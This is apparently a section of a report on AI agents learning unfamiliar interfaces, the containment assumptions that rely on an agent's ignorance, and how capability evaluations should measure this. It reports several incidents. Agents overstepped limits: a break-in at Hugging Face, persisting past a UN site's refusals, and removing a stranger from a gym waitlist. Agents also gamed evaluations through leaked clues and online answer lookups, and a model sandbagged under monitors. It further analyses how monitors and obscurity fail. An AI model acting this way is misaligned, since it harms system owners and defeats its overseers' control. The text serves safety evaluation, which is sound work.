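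ASD classifies the behavior as specification gaming, or reaching a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. It recommends giving agents only low-risk tasks and reviewing their actions, especially those that affect other people or services. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the case alongside AI companies' reports of hacking and deception by agents in tests. These reports had become a prominent subject after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July.

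### Scans of a United Nations statistics site

The second incident was much larger, but it is less certain who was responsible. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that agents made more than 16,000 scans of UNCTADstat, a United Nations statistics site, between April 13 and June 19, 2026. The agents were looking for public data, and when the site refused some of their requests, they found other ways to get it. Rowan Howard-Jones, the engineer who discovered the scans, considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

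Howard-Jones based this conclusion on several clues. Some pages the agents created had labels referring to ChatGPT or OpenAI. He also found 54 network addresses connected to related activity on a small public wiki. Of these, 45 had also been used to edit another wiki, where OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another earlier in the year. Anyone can write a label, so the overlap in addresses is the stronger evidence. But it is still indirect, and only OpenAI can check it against its records.

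OpenAI disclosed similar behavior on September 25, the day before Howard-Jones published his findings. Its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents accessed public information, and that OpenAI found no sign that they had used commission credentials or changed commission data. This disclosure makes the explanation for the UN scans more plausible but does not confirm it.

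The research lab Transluce reported further activity on government websites but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. It also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

OpenAI's review covers agents that used the internet during training and evaluation. According to Riley, the company said most of the activity it had examined so far was routine research, such as reading public web pages. Agents in training may behave differently from the versions customers use, so how often a behavior occurs in one group is a poor guide to how often it occurs in the other.

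Howard-Jones did not call the scans hacking. None of the data was secret, and UNCTADstat refused only 82 requests, about 0.5 percent of the total, for arriving too quickly. But the agents continued after these refusals. In the experiments with scrambled tools, the agents that learned the interface were more persistent than many of those that failed. On someone else's website, the same persistence can mean ignoring a limit the owner has set.

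The number of scans does not measure how fast the agents learned. The 16,000 scans over 68 days, about 235 per day, could have come from one very inefficient agent or from 1,000 agents that made an average of 16 each. Some may have been repeated downloads by agents that already understood the site. Only the operator's records could show how many agents there were, what tasks they had and how many probes each one made before it got the data.

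## What the evidence means for containment assumptions

Some containment assumptions are about access, such as that an agent does not have a password. Others are about knowledge, such as that it does not know which command opens a valve. An agent that learns quickly mainly threatens the assumptions about knowledge, which security engineers were debating long before AI agents existed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

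In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can easily change it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized the idea as "the enemy knows the system".

An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if its security depends on keeping the design of its cipher machines secret, one captured machine can force it to replace them all. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same reasoning to computer systems, writing that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords (quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). Engineers call reliance on attackers' ignorance security through obscurity.

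The scrambled tools illustrate why hiding a design gives weaker protection than requiring a key. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to assign 28 names to 28 tools, more than the number of possible 29-digit codes. An agent can still learn the assignment in 47 calls because it can work out the tools one at a time, whereas a wrong guess at a random 29-digit code rules out only that code.

The *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) from NIST, the US agency for technical standards, follows Kerckhoffs's principle in advising that security should not depend on keeping a system's implementation secret.

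In 2026, NHS England removed public access to some of its source code after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use an Anthropic model to find security flaws. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* argues that this was a mistake. On May 14, the UK's Government Digital Service told public bodies to keep publishing code by default, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*.

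The service's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, says that published code helps attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage. But attackers can also find weaknesses by probing a running service, so hiding the code mainly slows them down. The guidance also says that private code can create a false sense of security and make repairs seem less urgent.

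Public bodies must keep passwords out of all stored code, whether public or private. They should also leave details such as internal network addresses out of published code if they would help an attacker. A department can keep other code closed if it can describe a realistic way that publishing it could cause harm, but it has to review the exception periodically.

### "An agent will not use what it has not been told about"

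Ordinary software calls only the functions its programmers wrote into it. Someone who gives an agent a list of tools and a narrow task may expect the agent to stay within them too.

Many agents explore very little. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to freely explore simulated environments, such as a household, for up to 100 steps. The researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions in each environment, and they measured what share of these each agent found. Agents often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places, even after extensive training on completing tasks.

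However, training can change this habit. Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary practice with practice that rewarded agents for finding more of the environment. The agents then explored more widely and did better on tasks. The better performance gives developers a good reason to train agents this way, so the habit may become less common. Instructions can also change it, as they did in the experiment with long-division problems.

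Some agents have gone beyond their instructions without such encouragement, including the one that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

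The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may combine tools in ways nobody anticipated. It recommends that organizations assume agents may behave unexpectedly.

It is unsafe to assume that an agent won't explore beyond its instructions, even if that is true of most sessions. If an agent does so in one session out of 1,000, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day should expect about ten such cases.

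### "Removing names and documentation makes an interface unusable"

An agent that sees only random names cannot tell in advance which command reads a file and which one tests a connection. On average, the models in ScrambleToolBench completed only about a third as many episodes with scrambled names, which seems to support the containment assumption.

A containment measure has to work against the most capable agent that might encounter the interface, and three of the 15 models still completed every episode. The completion rate also doesn't count partial success. Toh and colleagues report that the models solved an average of 2.31 of the five tasks per episode with scrambled names, compared with 4.88 with normal names. GPT-5.4 completed only 10 percent of episodes but solved about two tasks per episode on average. If the aim is to keep an agent away from one particular file, the agent could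 still reach that file without finishing all five tasks.

Missing documentation matters less when the names are meaningful, as in the test with Slack, Box and similar services. The best models learned an invented programming language even with a partly wrong manual.

The assumption has more support when an interface also gives poor feedback, as the chess engines did. GPT-5 could not work out from experience which engines were stronger.

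Removing names and documentation slows an agent down, and how much depends largely on what the interface's responses reveal. It may stop a weak model, but the best models can still use an ordinary software interface.

### "Learning takes long enough for people to notice"

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes that can leave traces. Of the 47 calls that reveal what every tool in ScrambleToolBench does, 19 return an error because the agent does not yet know the right inputs. Anyone who read a log in which 40 percent of calls fail would probably find it suspicious.

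However, someone has to read it in time. At two seconds per call, the 47 calls take 94 seconds. If the tenth error triggers an alert about halfway through, a person has about 47 seconds to open the alert, understand it and stop the agent. On slow laboratory equipment, the same number of calls could take hours, so an hourly check might be enough.

Two 2026 incidents suggest that people can be slow to notice. OpenAI did not know about the July break-in while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The scans of the United Nations statistics site continued for more than two months and became public three months after they ended.

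The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents are difficult to monitor because they can work faster than people can follow, and their logs can be so long and repetitive that important events are hard to find. Some tools also act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors. The agencies recommend software that detects unusual behavior and can pause an agent without waiting for a person to respond.

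Probing can be hard to detect automatically because the errors it causes can look like ordinary ones. An agent that knows an interface well still gets errors when a server times out. If an alert goes off in 1 percent of normal sessions, a company with 10,000 sessions a day gets about 100 false alarms daily. Its staff could easily overlook ten sessions in which an agent was exploring.

The assumption holds only if an agent takes longer to learn the interface than people take to notice and respond. This is plausible for slow equipment under close supervision, but it is a poor assumption for software whose logs someone reviews once a day.

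### "Operating physical equipment needs a skilled person"

Experts can spend years learning to use a complicated machine, and some of what they know is not in any manual. If few people have this knowledge, the difficulty of operating the machine limits who can misuse it.

Trials with documented equipment weaken this assumption. Claude Opus 4.7 completed most of the robot dog tasks in minutes, and another agent learned to use a laboratory instrument from the manufacturer's help files. People prepared both setups, but no expert operated the equipment for either agent.

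Skilled people still mattered when a task required precise control or something went wrong. The microscope agents relied on an expert to teach them and misdiagnosed several unfamiliar faults. Opus 4.7 could not get the robot dog to retrieve the ball. Mistakes with physical equipment can also end the learning process.

The assumption covers both skill and physical presence, and the evidence against it mostly concerns skill. Boris Starkov, for example, had no background in security but could still help Claude Code with the old telephone. So an agent may need a person to press a button or load a sample, but that person does not have to be an expert. Even the need for a person is not permanent, since a robot arm in the chemistry laboratory could turn the knob on an ordinary hot plate.

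It is no longer safe to assume that only a skilled person can operate well-documented equipment with a software interface. The assumption is more plausible for machines that are undocumented, fragile or prone to hidden faults. But there is little direct evidence either way, because none of the trials deliberately withheld documentation.

### Measures that do not depend on ignorance

Suppose an agent has learned every command in a building's old heating system. Some measures would still stop it:

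- **Withheld credentials:** The system requires a random password that the agent does not have.
- **Missing permissions:** The agent's account can read temperatures but not change them.
- **Absent connections:** No network link exists between the agent and the heating system.

The microscope agent could not raise the voltage of the jammed motor because it lacked permission. Understanding the motor better would not have changed this.

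The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners recommend many measures of this kind. An agent should have only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends. It should need human approval for high-impact actions, as defined by the system's designers or operators. In its notice about the gym booking, ASD advises online services to authenticate users appropriately and to consider that agents might exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". If the booking system had let customers remove only themselves from a waiting list, the agent's command would have failed no matter how well it understood the system.

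These measures also depend on assumptions, but about the system rather than the agent's knowledge. An operator may believe that an agent has limited access when someone has granted it far more. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change almost any file. An employee asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority to request this.

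An agent that explores is more likely to run into such mistakes than one that uses only the tools it needs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The case for obscurity

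Obscurity can still be a useful extra layer of security. Governments often keep secret the designs of ciphers that protect classified information, although the ciphers may be just as secure if the designs become public.

One benefit of obscurity is that it makes an attack take more work. NIST advises that breaking into a system should take more work than the result is worth to the attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 25 actions to complete the five tasks in ScrambleToolBench with normal names, 81 with scrambled names, and 152 when some of the names changed after each task.

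Extra actions also give monitors more opportunities to notice the agent. Suppose each action independently has a 2 percent chance of triggering an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm in *n* actions is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This is about 40 percent for 25 actions, 80 percent for 81, and 95 percent for 152. The real difference could be larger, because failed guesses tend to look more suspicious than correct calls.

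Obscurity works better if the agent has little time to experiment. When some commands in ScrambleToolBench started a countdown of ten actions, the completion rate fell from 100 to 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 100 to 65 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Obscurity also works better if the interface changes, since the agent then has to relearn part of it. But frequent changes make a system harder for legitimate users to use.

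### The case against relying on it

Obscurity can quickly become less protective as models improve. The table shows the share of ScrambleToolBench episodes that older and newer models from the same two developers completed with scrambled names and without the harness that kept notes.

| Model | Fixed names | Changing names | Countdowns | Changing names, timeouts and countdowns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
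| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90 percent of episodes with the names changed. Someone who had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same conditions might have concluded that changing the names was enough to stop an agent. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1 percent in March to 99.9 percent in September, although part of this increase came from a harness that preserved more of the model's memory.

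Claude Sonnet 5 still completed no episodes when all three disturbances were combined. However, it nearly always failed because it ran out of the actions the experiment allowed. Toh and colleagues note that an agent allowed enough actions could still find the changed names through exhaustive search. The low scores therefore apply to a real system only if something also limits the agent's attempts in that system.

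An agent that can reuse notes also does not have to relearn an interface every time. With scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 56 extra actions over five tasks. If 100 later sessions can use its notes, that averages about half an action per session. Changing the interface makes some of the notes useless, but notes still helped on average in the experiments with changing names.

Toh and colleagues published their results in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown how long scrambled names would delay these models. Anyone who relies on such a delay has to measure it again when a stronger model appears.

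## How dangerous-capability evaluations should measure the ability

AI developers organize their dangerous-capability evaluations by type of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The ability to learn an undocumented interface could contribute to several of these harms, but current tests tend to measure it only indirectly.

### What the developers' frameworks cover

Large developers publish frameworks that define which capabilities require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies whether a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Learning unfamiliar interfaces is not a tracked area. The list may change, since OpenAI was preparing another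 version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. None mentions interface learning, although sabotage would be easier for a model that could work out how to use unfamiliar internal tools. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

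Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer by listing tool use among the "cross-cutting capabilities" that any risk assessment has to evaluate, along with agency, reasoning and scientific understanding. But as with ordinary benchmarks, a high score for tool use may only show that an agent can follow documentation.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

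Both conditions could involve unfamiliar systems, but some of the tests give the agent a lot of information. In ExploitBench, an agent has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent receives the source code, its change history, a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra scored 100 percent. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another test based on known flaws.

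OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections, where it found flaws that nobody had described. This required Astra to discover more for itself. However, browsers and operating systems are among the best-documented software, so even this result is weak evidence of how quickly Astra would learn to operate an obscure machine without a manual.

### Interfaces that a model cannot have memorized

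OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated Astra's perfect score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't explain its whole lead.

Recent material stops being new once a later model trains on it. A test of interface learning can avoid this by generating a new interface for every run, with random commands, inputs and hidden rules. Because the evaluators wrote the rules, they can calculate how many probes an ideal learner would need. In ScrambleToolBench, for example, 47 calls are enough to reveal every tool.

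Evaluators can check an existing test for memorized answers. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which an agent has to work out what a program does and recover a secret text called a flag. They asked the models for the flags without giving them the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4 percent of the challenges from picoCTF, the easier of two public collections. No model gave an exact flag for the harder collection, NYU-CTF.

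The researchers also renamed the challenges and reworded their descriptions, then had three models retry the ones they had solved. On NYU-CTF, the models failed 8 to 30 percent of these. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent that solves a challenge once will not always solve it again, even if nothing has changed.

### Clues that remain by accident

Evaluators can measure how much an agent depends on names by testing the same interface with and without semantic cues, as Toh and colleagues did, though a single name overlooked when removing the cues can spoil the comparison.

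OpenAI ran into this problem with a biology test in which the model had to predict which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the instructions did not state this. Some earlier development versions of the model worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

An evaluator should search the whole environment for leftover clues, including error messages, file names and settings, and should also check the agent's logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search the logs of agents on several benchmarks and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task.

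### ProtoArena: the same system with less information

Evaluators can also remove information other than names. In *ProtoArena*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied how much an agent knows about a whole system. They built 80 small networks of programs that communicate with one another, covering areas such as email, web services and sign-in systems. Each network has a known kind of weakness caused by how its parts interact. The agent has to produce a specified security effect by communicating with the running system, and can't read its source code.

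Every task has three versions:

- **Level 1:** The agent receives an explanation of the weakness, the layout of the system and step-by-step guidance.
- **Level 2:** It receives the explanation and the layout, but no steps.
- **Level 3:** It receives only the points of access, the permitted actions, the budget and the effect it has to produce.

The system, goal, budget and scoring stay the same at every level. Monitors outside the agent's control collect network traffic and logs. Software then checks whether the effect occurred, and a language model reviews the evidence. The reviewer can reject an apparent success but can't overturn a failed check. The table shows how many of the 80 tasks each model solved.

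| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 28 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 | 17 | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 failed more than half of the tasks even with the detailed guidance at level 1, so many of its level 3 failures probably did not come from an inability to learn the system. Its success rate fell from 48.8 percent at level 1 to 12.5 percent at level 3. It completed 11 fewer tasks without the steps, and another 18 fewer when it also lacked the explanation and layout. The other four models also lost more tasks in the second change than in the first.

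This second change removes information about both how the system is connected and what is wrong with it. An agent might work out all the connections and still fail to find the weakness. To measure interface learning separately, evaluators could use the same networks but set a harmless goal, such as delivering a message by an unusual route.

ProtoArena also uses standard protocols, so an agent that doesn't know which protocol it is facing may recognize it from the first response and rely on what it learned in training. Miao and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models had seen related material.

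Each model had one recorded result per task and level, so small differences between models mean little. At level 3, the gap between the best and worst models is three tasks out of 80. The scores may also understate what current agents can do, because Miao and colleagues did not test stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Success at different budgets

A single success rate depends on where the evaluator stops the test. Suppose two agents try to learn the same set of interfaces, and the table shows how many they have learned after a certain number of actions:

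| Actions allowed | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 30% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 0% | 5% | 40% | 75% | 90% |

Agent A looks far more capable in a test that stops at 50 actions, but Agent B does in one that stops at 400. Someone whose alarm would stop an agent after 50 actions should worry more about A, while someone who rarely checks the logs should worry more about B.

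Evaluators can fill in every column from one experiment by running each agent to the highest limit and recording when it succeeds. However, an agent that knows its limit may explore differently when the limit is low, so some runs are worth repeating with the lower limit stated.

The shape of the curve also shows whether a higher action limit would change the results. A's results stop improving after 100 actions, but B's are still improving at 400, so 90 percent may understate B's ability.

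When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget per challenge from $3 to $5, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 14 percent of the challenges it had previously failed. Telling OpenAI's Codex model to keep trying helped in 15 percent of its failures. The researchers conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. But the budget increase was small, and a determined user could spend a hundred times as much. Some of the successes might also have occurred with a second attempt at the original budget.

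Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. In tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, Opus 4.7 solved 51.7 percent of the harder challenges at the low setting and 44.8 percent at the extra-high setting. To find the worst case, evaluators should therefore try several settings instead of assuming that the highest is strongest.

### Reveree: scoring stages of work

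Two agents may both score zero on a test even though one understood the interface and made an error in the last step, while the other never found a working command. The first could become dangerous after a small improvement.

Reveree divides reverse engineering into eight stages. Software checks the stages that leave a visible trace, such as submitting the right flag. A language model judges the stages that require understanding by reading the record of the agent's work. It is not shown whether the agent succeeded, and it must support every positive judgment with a quotation from the record. A human expert checked 15 runs and agreed with 113 of the 120 stage results. In six of the seven disagreements, the language model was too strict.

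The table shows how many successful and failed runs reached each stage on the harder NYU-CTF challenges.

| Stage | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identify the type of file | 100% | 99% |
| Display the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the parts that control the result | 54% | 54% |
| Recognize the main calculation | 76% | 46% |
| Name the calculation | 44% | 21% |
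| State what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a program that finds the answer | 81% | 54% |
| Submit the correct flag | 100% | 0% |

Agents in failed runs, like those in successful runs, could usually open and inspect the program, but they were much less likely to recognize its main calculation.

Models can also rank differently by stage score than by solve rate. Across both collections, Codex had the lowest solve rate of nine models (44.7 percent) but reached the largest average share of stages (62.1 percent). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate (62.4 percent) and reached an average of 56.3 percent of stages. Codex gave up in 98 percent of its failures, so a small change in its persistence might matter more than you would expect from its solve rate.

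The solve rate and the stage scores are more informative together than separately, because an agent that reaches more stages is not always more capable. On the easier picoCTF challenges, failed runs reached slightly more stages on average than successful ones, because successful agents often found a shortcut.

A similar scale for interfaces could record whether an agent has found a command, learned its inputs, correctly predicted its effect, used it to reach a goal, and noticed when it changed. Predictions would be especially useful because an agent that reaches the goal but predicts badly has probably succeeded by brute force. To collect them, the evaluator could ask the agent before some actions what it expects to happen. These questions might encourage the agent to think more carefully, so the evaluator should leave them out of some runs.

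### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose an agent fails to learn an interface in all of 20 independent episodes. It is tempting to conclude that the agent can't do it, but an agent that succeeds 14 percent of the time would also fail 20 times in a row fairly often. The chance is

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only success rates above about 14 percent. For *n* episodes without a success, the highest rate that remains plausible is

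1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Episodes, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 14 percent success rate can be a serious risk, because someone who runs the agent ten times has a 78 percent chance of at least one success. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs about 300 episodes with no successes.

Perfect results are also uncertain when they come from few runs. In the check of Reveree's scoring, the expert agreed with the software on the first stage in all 15 runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate extends down to 79.6 percent.

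The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and represent the situation the evaluator cares about. If all 20 use the same interface, they show how often the agent fails on that interface but little about others. If the agent keeps notes between episodes, an early mistake can affect every later episode. A better plan is to use many interfaces, with several fresh attempts at each, and report the variation between interfaces separately from the variation between attempts.

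### Human baselines

An agent that needs 80 actions to learn an interface may be fast or slow, depending on how many a person would need. Without a measured human baseline, evaluators have to rely on judgment. For several of its newer biology tests, OpenAI used a survey of 14 experts to help choose the score that would cause concern, and it acknowledges that setting such a threshold is difficult.

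TroubleshootingBench tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote down procedures from their own work that were not available online. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 percent. Astra scored 48.4 percent.

A human baseline for interface learning should include both beginners and people who operate similar equipment. Beginners' results show how hard the interface is without special knowledge, which helps test the assumption that only a skilled person could use it. Comparing the agent with experienced operators shows how much it could still improve. Everyone should get the same information and action limit as the agent, and the results should include people who give up, whom the ARC-AGI-3 baseline leaves out.

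### Harnesses and repeated runs

Memory and other features of a harness can greatly change how fast an agent learns, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, but comparisons across harnesses are uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues selected nine models and nine benchmarks. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. They then ran the models 21,730 times in total, for about $40,000.

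They also found that a harness can distort scores in either direction. Some harnesses failed without reporting an error, which made the model look weaker. Another leaked information about the test to the agent, so the researchers had to discard the results from that harness.

An evaluation of interface learning should use at least one simple harness, to allow comparisons between models, and the strongest harness available, to estimate the worst case. Google DeepMind aims to give models suitable harnesses and enough computing power in its tests. It also warns that others may put much more effort than its own evaluators into bringing out a model's abilities. ProtoArena and Reveree each used only one harness, so their scores could understate what the models can do.

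Evaluators should report the average run as well as the best one, because the best run can show a level of performance that agents don't reach reliably until months later. ExploitBench combines five attempts at each task and gives full credit if any achieves a complete attack. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would therefore earn full credit on about 67 percent of tasks.

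### The cost of irreversible errors

Most simulated interfaces let an agent try again after any mistake. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on a customer-service benchmark sometimes did things that would be disastrous in a real product, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. They argue that current evaluations rarely detect or penalize such mistakes.

Suppose an agent needs 47 probes to learn an interface, and each probe has a 1 percent chance of permanently shutting the system down. The agent has a 62 percent chance of finishing, even if it always succeeds in a simulator that it can reset. Testing it only in the simulator would overstate the risk to the real system.

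Evaluators could run the same interface twice, once with unlimited resets and once with some actions ending the episode. This is more informative than subtracting points for each error, because a combined score doesn't distinguish an agent that learned slowly from one that learned quickly but broke something. The test should also record damage separately, because breaking a system is a failure when the goal is to use it but may be what an attacker wants.

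### When to test again

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The same rule would suit interface learning, with two additions.

Evaluators should repeat the test when the harness changes, because better memory can improve an agent even if the model stays the same. They should also repeat it periodically even when nothing seems to have changed, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different one under the same name without notice.

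Old tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has stopped using two of its earlier cybersecurity tests because recent models score close to the maximum. A generator can create harder interfaces by adding hidden states, delays or drift. But each new set should include some of the old difficulty levels so evaluators can still compare models over time.

A predecessor's score is not a safe estimate of a new model's score. In tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 48.8 percent of challenges, while the older GPT-5 solved 54.7 percent.

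### Would artificial interfaces predict real ones?

Skill at one kind of interface often does not transfer to another, as GPT-6 Astra's failures on the moving-view drag task showed. In ProtoArena, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score at every level, but Qwen3.8-Max, one of the weakest models overall, solved the most sign-in tasks at level 3. There were only four such tasks, so the result could be chance, but it is another reason to doubt that one number can describe the ability.

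Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing several kinds of interface and scoring each separately. They can also include a few real devices with altered commands and check whether the artificial tests predict success on them. Until someone does this, an agent's success on an artificial test will be more informative than its failure. An agent that learns an interface without helpful names has shown that hiding the names would not stop it, but one that fails might still succeed on a real system, which may have useful labels and informative errors.

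### Would a general score add anything?

OpenAI did not use a separate score for interface learning when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If a test already shows that a model can attack well-protected systems, knowing how fast it learns to operate a simulated control panel may not change which safeguards it needs. Extra tests also take time and money that evaluators could spend on the most serious risks.

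This objection is persuasive for decisions about whether to release a model, but weaker for decisions about containment. ExploitBench gives the agent source code and documentation, so a factory can't use the scores to estimate whether its undocumented controls would delay an agent by five minutes or five days. Domain tests also leave gaps between domains, and the same ability could help an agent operate laboratory equipment, a company's internal tools or a building's heating. A small set of generated interfaces would be cheap compared with expert-led tests, and evaluators could use a sudden rise in the score to decide where to look more closely.

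### Would publishing the tests train the ability?

A program that generates test interfaces can also generate training material. Lu and colleagues showed how effective such practice can be by training a small model on screen tasks.

Keeping a test secret would probably slow progress only slightly, because customers want agents that can handle unfamiliar software, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to train this ability. But training on a published test would make its scores less meaningful, and publishing a generator for industrial controls could do more harm than publishing one for games.

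A compromise is to publish the design, sample interfaces and overall scores while keeping the generator and the test interfaces private. Independent evaluators could hold the private materials, so that outsiders don't have to trust the developer's results. Keeping them private makes the results harder to reproduce, and the evaluators would need enough access to run the test properly.

### Could a model hide the ability?

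A model that recognizes a test may deliberately do worse. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This shows that Astra can hide its ability when prompted, but not that it does so on its own.

Models can also score too low because they refuse to help. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra's score rises from 48.4 to 63.5 percent after an adjustment for refusals. For some biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model to avoid this problem.

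Evaluators can measure interface learning with harmless goals, such as turning on a simulated lamp. An agent has no reason to refuse such a task, and the task doesn't look like a test of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can also compare the result with the model's performance in ordinary work. If a model quickly learns unfamiliar software for customers but fails with a similar interface in a safety test, evaluators should investigate why.

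Evaluators can also check for unused ability by training the model briefly on a few similar interfaces. A large improvement after so little training would suggest that the model already had the ability and was not using it. Without an improvement, the model may still be performing below its ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.
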